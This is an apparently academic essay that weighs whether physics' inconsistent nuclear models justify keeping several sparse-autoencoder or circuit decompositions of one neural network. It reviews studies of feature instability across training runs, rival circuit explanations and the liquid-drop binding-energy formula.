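# Inconsistent scientific models of one system as a precedent for keeping several decompositions of a neural network

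## Decompositions of a network and the appeal to scientific practice

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers look for parts of the network that do identifiable jobs, then try to work out how those parts work together. To do this, they need a way to divide up the network. A persistent difficulty is that different methods, and even repeated runs of one method, divide the same network differently.

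One reaction is that the methods are still too poor to find the right division. Another is that there may be no single right division, and that other sciences do well enough without one. Nuclear physicists use models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other. Physicists can also describe the same situation in many coordinate systems, or in many gauges (descriptions that differ by a definite rule but agree on everything physical). Whether a network should be held to a stricter standard depends on how those cases work, what a division of a network is, and when two divisions really disagree.

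### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector, called its activation, in which each number belongs to one artificial neuron. Decomposing an activation neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. On this hypothesis, each property has its own direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few properties are present at once.

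If that is right, one should look for directions and not for neurons. A decomposition of this kind writes the activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ Fa

Here h is the activation, a vector of n numbers. F is a table with n rows and m columns. Each column is a feature, a direction that researchers hope to read as standing for something, and the whole table is the dictionary. The list a holds m feature activations, one for each feature, which give the strength of that feature on this input. Written out, h is roughly a₁ times the first direction plus a₂ times the second, and so on. (In practice researchers also add a constant vector, which makes no difference to what follows.)

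The dictionary usually has more features than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. When m is larger than n, the equation no longer determines a uniquely. For example, the activation h = (1, 1) can be written in several ways using a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. It is the sum of the first two directions, and it is also √2 times the diagonal. Any weighted average of these two solutions also gives h. Since all of them reconstruct h exactly, choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy.

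In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), sparsity does the choosing. An SAE is a small network with two stages. The encoder takes h and computes the feature activations a, setting most of them to zero; the decoder multiplies a by F to rebuild h. Training adjusts both stages so as to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activations:

‖h − Fa‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

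The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the small example, the penalty is 2 for the first answer and about 1.41 for the diagonal, so training favors the diagonal.

Neither term depends on what the network does with h afterwards. Bricken and colleagues point this out, and they left the later effects of each feature out of training so that they could use them as a check. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise treat recovering a network's underlying structure as separate from reconstruction and sparsity. The approximation error behind the sign ≈ can also be large. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when researchers replaced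 activations in the language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### The hope of finding a network's own features

Much of the work on SAEs began from the hope that they would find the features the network itself uses. Sharkey and colleagues described the aim as carving a network "at its joints". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, make this hope precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing the network represents is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, but are unsure whether such units exist for some other method to find. Bricken and colleagues had already left open whether models are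 in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though they noted that similar features turn up in different models, which suggests that features are more than an accident of one network.

This matters for AI safety because, if a network had a complete list of features, each with a clear meaning, one could in principle search the list for dangerous ones. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) asked what would have to be true for this plan to work. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity.

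The post separates three claims that are usually made together. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space. The strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity were both true, a big enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good and that the strong picture is probably false.

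Part of the trouble is that it is unclear which concepts are simple. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler or less simple than "dog". Larger dictionaries do not settle this, because a dictionary with one feature for every data point would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it. Some variables in a computation also don't match anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

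Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, meaning knowledge that a system has only in the way it behaves. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, the reasons for that preference may not be written down anywhere in the program.

Smith gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour (red, green, blue) and three for shape (circle, square, triangle). A dictionary of those six features is accurate, and so is a dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary because it needs only one active feature per object, while the six-feature dictionary needs two. An SAE with room for nine features may therefore learn the combinations, even though the network, by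 assumption, uses six.

These doubts do not amount to pluralism, the view that we may keep several decompositions of one network without any of them being the correct one. In the example there is a fact about which dictionary matches the network, and Smith complains that an SAE can miss it. The point about tacit knowledge is similar, since the right explanation may exist without being a list of features. In the discussion under the post, a reader compared the argument to physicists' use of normal modes, basis sets and quasiparticles, which are convenient ways to redescribe a complicated system. Smith was not persuaded, and replied that Dennett and Wittgenstein were working on the same problem as interpretability researchers, whereas physicists with their virtual particles were not.

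Smith did mention evidence that bears directly on uniqueness. The stronger hypotheses seem to predict that a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE will settle on a fixed set of true features, but in 2024 Smith knew of no sign of this, even in toy models.

### The argument from precedent

Other writers take the same lack of convergence and draw a different moral. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

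1. Mature sciences keep several models of one target system (the thing the models are models of) and do not count it as a failure that no single model is the correct one.
2. A trained neural network is a complex system, like the systems those sciences study.
3. So the demand for one true decomposition of a network is unwarranted.

The fullest statement comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, mostly philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen. They object to what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. They argue that talk of "ground truth" features or natural joints assumes there is only one correct way to divide a network, regardless of what one wants to explain.

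The main example is feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. How many features appear, and how specific they are, depends on the experimenter's settings, and nobody has a principled way to say which setting is right. Williams and colleagues reply that this is a problem only if there is a single right answer.

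They then turn to the life sciences, where biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and find mechanisms at each level. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when they describe a brain circuit, but explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels when they describe the neuron itself. Neither level is the real one, and the choice between them depends on the researcher's purpose. In the same way, they suggest, one decomposition may be useful for controlling a network's outputs and another for detecting deception. They link this to explanatory pluralism, citing the philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell, and conclude that decompositions should be judged by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror a unique real structure.

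The appeal to scientific practice is hard to fault as a warning against assuming in advance that a network has one correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues grant that some interpretability researchers already think this way, and say that philosophy helps by separating real obstacles from artefacts of a way of explaining. A single clear precedent is enough to show that a system can lack a uniquely correct model without anyone having made a mistake. But their conclusion about how to judge decompositions goes further than the biological examples support. Biologists who study ion channels and biologists who study organs both take the things they study to be real. A claim about an ion channel can be false, and being useful elsewhere wouldn't make it true. The examples support the view that one system has real structure at many levels, which doesn't imply that real structure is the wrong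 thing to look for.

Levels also account for only some of the differences between decompositions. A base64 feature and its three successors do look like coarse and fine descriptions of the same thing. But two SAEs of equal size that differ only in their seed (the random starting point of training) also learn partly different features, and neither SAE is at a higher level than the other.

Mitchell's position is narrower than a pluralist about decompositions might want. In *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, Mitchell (2023) defends what she calls compatible pluralism. Every model leaves something out, and different models leave out different things. When studying how a protein folds, physicists treat the surrounding water as uniform, chemists describe how the water interacts with the protein but ignore the other molecules in the cell, and biologists include those molecules. Mitchell holds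 that because there is only one world, accounts of its different features "must not contradict" each other if stated as propositions.

Mitchell's hardest case is one where the models do seem to contradict each other. Biochemists determine protein structures by X-ray crystallography and by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and a comparison covering 109 nearly identical proteins found that the two methods gave surprisingly dissimilar structures. She says that both can be correct, because X-rays interact with the atoms' electron clouds and NMR with their nuclei. She adds that if the structures were read as plain statements about where the atoms are, they would contradict each other and at most one could be true. Her explanation depends on the two methods interacting with different aspects of the protein, so it does not extend to two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same objective.

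Mitchell also expects scientists to integrate their partial models, but in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?*, Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) use cases from biology to argue that integration is sometimes neither desirable nor achievable.

One can accept that decompositions are not unique without being a pluralist. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that SAE features are not a unique decomposition and that, as mechanisms, they are "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence does not settle which of them are right. They advise treating the choice of unit (neuron, feature, circuit or something larger) as a hypothesis to test, and looking for whatever stays the same across training runs and conditions. They too reason from precedent, citing neuroscience, where researchers began with single selective cells and had to move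 on to whole populations. They take that history as a reason to keep revising the unit of explanation, and do not suggest that any unit will do.

### When two models contradict each other

Premise 1 conflates several situations, only some of which involve a contradiction. *Multiple models, one explanation* (Lisciandra and Korbmacher, 2021) provides a way to sort them. It starts from what philosophers call the problem of inconsistent models, which is how models that contradict each other can together give coherent information about one target system. The problem is most serious for realists, who take a successful model to be at least partly true of its target, because two inconsistent models cannot both be accurate. Instrumentalists, who take models only as tools for prediction, avoid that difficulty, but anyone who wants the models to explain something together still needs the explanation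 to be coherent. In many cases a whole community knows about the inconsistency and goes on using both models, as physicists did when they treated light as waves and as particles, so the problem can't be dismissed as a disagreement that scientists will resolve later.

Models can represent the same system in different ways and still be compatible. When they are inconsistent, Lisciandra and Korbmacher distinguish three places where the inconsistency may lie. The models may share their structure and differ only in parameter values or starting conditions, like two runs of one climate simulation from slightly different weather. They may conflict in their idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods that keep a model simple or solvable. This is fairly harmless, since the models can still represent the same mechanism. Or they may conflict in their core assumptions and so represent the system as having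 different mechanisms. Lisciandra and Korbmacher think only this last kind of inconsistency raises the problem directly.

All three have counterparts among SAEs. Two runs with different seeds rest on the same assumption, that activations are sparse sums of directions, but produce different directions. The idealisations conflict in two SAE designs that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. One allows exactly the same number of active features on every input, and the other shares out a budget of active features over a batch of inputs. Using the first design doesn't require believing that a network really uses, say, fifty features on every input. The six-feature and nine-feature accounts of coloured shapes differ in their core, provided each is an account of how the network works.

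As arithmetic, two dictionaries never contradict each other. The statements h ≈ Fa and h ≈ Ga′, where G is a second dictionary and a′ its feature activations, can both be true of one activation, just as 12 is both 7 + 5 and 10 + 2. It is also consistent to claim that the features in F are among the variables the network computes with and that the features in G are too, because the network might use both sets. The dictionaries conflict when each comes with the claim that its features are the only variables the network computes with.

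At that point the two accounts also make different predictions. Suppose the training data contained no blue triangles. If the later layers work with colour and shape separately, the network should handle its first blue triangle as something blue and as something triangular. If they work with nine separate cases, one of which never came up in training, we have no reason to expect this.

*Why integrative pluralism?*, an essay on the same theme as Mitchell's, makes a similar point about causal models. Each model describes what would happen if nothing else interfered, so the models need not conflict with one another, but they can conflict when scientists apply them to the same concrete event. Dictionaries can conflict in a similar way when researchers use them to explain why a network gave a particular answer to a particular prompt.

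Some apparent conflicts between decompositions are merely verbal. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. A list of neurons and a list of dictionary elements therefore need not conflict, even if both are called "features".

### Four questions for each precedent

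Whether a scientific precedent carries over to networks depends on why scientists keep several descriptions in that case. Four questions bring the reasons out.

If every statement in one description can be translated into the other and back without loss, the two make the same claims about the world, and asking which is correct is like asking whether a distance is really in miles or in kilometres. Mitchell warns that such a translation isn't guaranteed between partial models. The coloured shapes show how one can fail. Nine features translate easily into six, since "blue square" becomes "blue" plus "square". But suppose a picture contains a blue square and a red circle, and their directions add. In the six-feature description, the active features are blue, red, square and circle. Translating back into nine features could give either the original pair or a blue circle and a red square, and both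 answers are equally sparse.

If a fuller theory lets us work out when each description holds, the simpler descriptions are approximations with known limits, and it is easy to see why scientists keep them. Researchers with access to a network's weights can compute every activation exactly, which is more than any biologist can do for a cell. But that exact record is not yet a theory of when a given dictionary will be reliable.

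Many philosophers deal with inconsistent models by assigning each to its own purpose or context. Lisciandra and Korbmacher object that this stops working when scientists use several inconsistent models to account for one phenomenon. Both situations occur with SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one system that removes information about a text's language to improve searches across languages, and other work that strengthens this information to control the language of the output. Those uses have different purposes, whereas two dictionaries that are each offered as a list of the variables behind one output serve the same purpose.

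If no result could count against a decomposition, it is a notation or a tool, and there is no harm in keeping several of those. The obvious test of an SAE feature is to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. This test is weaker than it looks, because the change can act through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case in which researchers edited a direction and got the expected change of answer. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. For a claim about mechanism, they therefore also ask for controls for reconstruction error, changes of input that alter only the meaning in question, and tests of other pathways that could produce the same effect.

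## How decompositions of one network differ

Researchers can get rival decompositions of one network by training the same kind of SAE from different seeds or with different dictionary sizes. They can also look for the algorithm the network carries out and find that more than one candidate passes their tests. These cases differ enough that a scientific precedent could apply to one and not the others.

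### Two runs from different seeds

The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so two dictionaries cannot simply be compared column by column. Shuffling the columns of F, and the feature activations with them, rearranges the numbers but changes nothing of substance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore paired the features before comparing them. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

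Each feature has two directions, one that the encoder uses to detect it and one that the decoder uses to write it back. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching on both. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner in both cases, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much smaller than chance would usually give, because two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

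The first pair of SAEs, with 32,768 features each, was trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, yet they shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, shared 30%.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One run contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test scored that description 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would not have found the first feature. The share of an SAE's features with no counterpart in any other run falls slowly as runs are added, and with nine runs it was still about 35%.

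Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to the training objective, which has many local optima, so a run's result depends on its starting point. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, similarly reports that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds, although broader semantic clusters may be more stable.

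*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that feature activations often vary between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable. Researchers would then have two nearly identical lists of features but different results for which features are present in a given sentence.

### What recurs when the features do not

When a feature fails to reappear in a second run, the second SAE may not cover that region of activation space, or it may cover it with different directions. Two people can similarly draw axes for the same tabletop without choosing any line in common. Matching features one by one can't distinguish these cases.

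Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) set out to separate them in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used the TopK design, which fixes the number of active features per input (here 64). They took one SAE as an anchor and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. That count divided by 95 is the feature's reappearance probability.

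The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Neither these figures nor the much lower 30% gives a general rate at which features recur, because the experiments differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule (Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions).

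Individually, the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of deleting each kind, they allowed for this difference by deleting four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features mostly tracked spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often tracked phrases and constructions, such as "so as to".

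The effective rank of a set of directions measures roughly how many dimensions the set fills. It was 59–65% of the dimensions of activation space for a run's unstable features and 80–81% for its stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues then found the few directions that best summarise one run's unstable features, and these also summarised the unstable features of other runs accurately. The subspace that the unstable features span (the set of all vectors one can build from them) therefore largely recurred across runs, even though the individual features did not.

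Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 lying in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it, so many sets of directions can reconstruct the data, and which set an SAE learns depends on the seed.

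It is less certain how far this explains GPT-2. Two random subspaces that each took up three-fifths of the dimensions would already overlap a good deal. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to identify one run's unstable features from their directions alone did almost as well on other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

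To make use of this recurrence, they pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly tuned the resulting SAE. It rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. A dictionary made from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from scratch for the same short time. So for this layer, at least, good reconstruction does not depend on features that happen to arise in a single run. However, tuning made some of the chosen features less likely to reappear, which suggests that the less reproducible directions contribute something to reconstruction.

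As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Almost all the stable features disappeared, but automated descriptions of the remaining ones could still get high scores. A sensible-sounding description is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the network.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Feature splitting is only one effect of enlarging a dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In a method they call stitching, they add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already captured that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they swap the overlapping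 features for their counterparts in the larger SAE.

Running this test on every combination of features would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a guide. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. In the step from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 fell below this threshold. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's errors were 2.52 and 2.23.

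The other features of the larger dictionary covered information that the smaller one already captured. Some were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary, as with base64. Others resembled several of its features at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square", so a larger dictionary can combine features as well as split them.

To see what the merged features were made of, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one SAE, treating them as if they were activations. The meta-SAE rebuilt each feature from an average of four simpler parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature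 from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The "Einstein" feature is partly a compound of simpler features. Translating between a large and a small dictionary therefore works in some places but loses information in others.

These results only partly support pluralism. Splitting looks like a choice of level of detail, which can reasonably depend on the purpose. But a dictionary with no feature for "make sure" omits information about that phrase rather than offering another perspective on it, as its higher error on those inputs shows. Leask and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, but some sizes still capture more information about the activations than others.

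### Many algorithms for one small network

When SAEs decompose a network differently, one can always suspect that imperfect training is the cause. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough that they could search all or nearly all of the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

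They use "explanation" to mean an algorithm together with a mapping from each of its steps to the place in the network where that step happens. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same explanatory goal and strategy of simplification but differ in the algorithm or its location. Because the goal and strategy are the same, nobody can reconcile the two explanations by saying that they answer different questions or leave out different details.

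Interpretability researchers have two main strategies for finding such explanations, and Méloux and colleagues tested both. The first begins with an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, and not both", which has two intermediate steps, "at least one" and "both". To test the hypothesis that a certain neuron carries "at least one", researchers feed in (0, 0) and record the neuron's activation. They then feed in (1, 0), but overwrite the neuron's activation with the recorded value. In the algorithm, making "at least one" false changes the answer from 1 to 0. If the network's output changes in the same way, the hypothesis passes for this pair of inputs. The four possible inputs form sixteen ordered pairs, and a perfect score requires agreement on all of them for every intermediate step.

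Even this demanding causal test did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Both passed perfectly, and they could be mapped onto the network in a total of 159 different ways.

The second strategy begins with a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that can perform the task alone. Méloux and colleagues tested every candidate circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then searched each of these for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

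Part of the total of 45,543 comes from the choice of cut-offs. A neuron might have an activation of 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when only one of them is, and 2 when both are. Reading it as a logic gate requires choosing a cut-off. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Both readings are true of the neuron, which carries more information than either gate, and they conflict only if each is offered as the sole account. The total therefore overstates how many different things the network might be doing, though this doesn't resolve the conflict between the two algorithms that both passed the interventions.

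The result held in other networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of readings, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

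Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that a network has several explanations. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it, even if other explanations do so too. Someone who wants more than this will need stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, including those it would otherwise leave out, and about testing explanations against several criteria at once. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as it may be for physical theories that make identical predictions.

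Differences between decompositions matter more to a realist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that anyone who hopes to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

### Rival circuits in language models

Toy networks might be a special case, but three studies from 2026 look for the same thing in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which many researchers would take as evidence of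 different mechanisms.

When Makou and colleagues tried each circuit on the other kinds of token, the apparent specialisation disappeared. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The tests can detect a real difference, as they did in small models trained to follow two different rules with different components. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method draws from a family of equivalent circuits.

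*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, examines circuits that result from different but defensible choices of analysis, and reports that they are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers should therefore test in each case whether two circuits are variants of one mechanism.

Networks can also contain real redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions in three small language models. One question, about the Lion King, requires identifying the main character (Simba) to reach the answer (Scar). Yavuz replaced the activations of twelve chosen neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba.

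Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer alone. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz treats that pattern as exploratory. Two groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer without contradiction, but a researcher who had found only one of them would have been wrong to call it the mechanism.

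### How much of the variety can be removed

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers have given up too early on agreement between runs. They want consistency to be a standard measure of an SAE's quality, reported alongside reconstruction error. If every run yields new features, researchers have to start interpreting them again each time, and nobody can properly replicate a finding about a particular feature.

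Their own measure is the average cosine similarity between the features of two runs after Hungarian matching, ignoring sign. It was 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M. This is not comparable with a 30% overlap, because a pair with a similarity of 0.6 counts toward the average but not toward an overlap with a threshold of 0.7. Still, 0.80 is high, and features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. Another language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10. The pairs with the most similar directions scored 8.28 on average, and those with the least similar scored 1.71.

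Song and colleagues support this with a theorem from the mathematics of sparse representation. Suppose a dictionary can write every activation exactly as a sum of at most k of its features, and no two different combinations of at most k features give the same activation. Then, if the data are varied enough, any other dictionary that meets both conditions must have the same features, apart from their order and scaling. The dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal meets the second condition if only one feature may be active at a time, but not if two may be, because (1, 1) can then be written either as the diagonal alone or as the sum of the other two.

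The twenty features in a plane fail for the same reason, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the case where Gerasimov and colleagues found instability. Real SAEs also do not reconstruct activations exactly. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2, for example, captured about 89% of the variance.

Studies also disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent and the standard SAE, which penalizes the sum of feature activations, less so. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose standard SAEs had almost no unstable features but captured less of the variance (83–86%). The conflict may arise because Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency and because their average includes rarely active features, which were numerous in their standard SAE. The effect of frequency is undisputed. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs,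 average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This matters for safety work because the important feature may be a rare one.

They trained SAEs with room for 160 features on artificial data with 80 known features. Each run matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. With so much spare room, several learned features could stand in for one true feature, and different runs learned different ones. The data had a correct dictionary by construction, so disagreement between SAEs does not prove that no correct dictionary exists.

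Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is unlikely for real data. They argue that even if features are merely useful, a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. That seems right, and the results from pooled dictionaries also suggest that some of the differences between SAEs come from how people train them and that better training removes these differences. This explanation doesn't apply to the XOR network, because the search covered every circuit and the rival algorithms had perfect scores.

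### The kinds of difference

The comparisons with other sciences will need these differences kept apart:

- Two dictionaries use different directions to span much the same subspace, as the unstable features of different seeds appear to do.
- One dictionary has several narrow features where another has a single broad one.
- One dictionary merges features that another keeps separate, and translation between them loses something.
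- One dictionary contains information that another lacks.
- Two explanations place the same algorithm, or the same effect on an answer, in different parts of the network.
- Two explanations attribute different algorithms to the network, and both pass the same causal tests.

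## The liquid-drop and shell models of the atomic nucleus

The philosophers Margaret Morrison and Michela Massimi both use the atomic nucleus as a leading example of inconsistent models. A nucleus consists of protons, which repel each other electrically, and neutrons, which have no charge. A strong attraction holds these particles, called nucleons, together, but it reaches little further than the nearest neighbours. One model treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, and another treats it as a set of nucleons that each follow their own orbit, almost as if the others were not there.

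In her Nobel lecture, *The shell model*, Goeppert Mayer (1963) said that physicists would completely understand nuclear structure only when they could calculate the properties of nuclei from the forces between nucleons. They were far from being able to do this at the time, and for most purposes they relied on models.

### A drop of nuclear fluid

The liquid-drop model starts from two facts about nuclei. Large and small nuclei have about the same density, so the volume grows in proportion to the number of nucleons. The nuclear force also saturates, meaning each nucleon interacts only with those close by, as INFLIBNET's *Nuclear Models-1* explains. Molecules in a drop of water behave similarly.

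The model's main product is a formula for the binding energy B, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate nucleons. For a nucleus with Z protons, N neutrons and A = Z + N nucleons in all, it is:

B = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + pairing

The first term is the attraction between neighbours, which is proportional to the number of nucleons. The second corrects for the nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and is proportional to the surface area, which grows as the two-thirds power of the volume. The third is the electric repulsion between protons, which is proportional to the number of proton pairs divided by the radius.

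The other two terms have no counterpart in water, so even the formula of the "drop" model is not purely a theory of a classical liquid. The fourth term lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. It comes largely from the quantum mechanical exclusion principle, which prevents two nucleons of the same kind from occupying the same state, so surplus neutrons have to go into states of higher energy. The pairing term slightly raises the binding energy when Z and N are both even and slightly lowers it when both are odd.

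Physicists find the coefficients by fitting the formula to measured masses. Royer and Gautier, in *On the coefficients and terms of the liquid drop model*, used 1,522 nuclei and obtained 15.7827, 17.9042, 0.72404 and 23.7193 for a₁ to a₄, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), with a pairing energy of 11/√A. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, which gives:

| Term | Contribution to the binding of lead-208 (MeV) |
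|---|---|
| Volume | +3,282.8 |
| Surface | −628.5 |
| Electric repulsion | −811.7 |
| Unequal numbers | −220.8 |
| Pairing | +0.8 |
| Total | 1,622.6 |

*Structure of the doubly magic nuclei 208Pb and 266Pb* (Bonaiti, Hagen and Papenbrock, 2025) gives the measured value as 1,636.3 MeV. A formula with a handful of constants therefore comes within 1% of the binding energy of a system of 208 strongly interacting particles. It falls short by 13.7 MeV, which is still a large error by the standards of nuclear physics.

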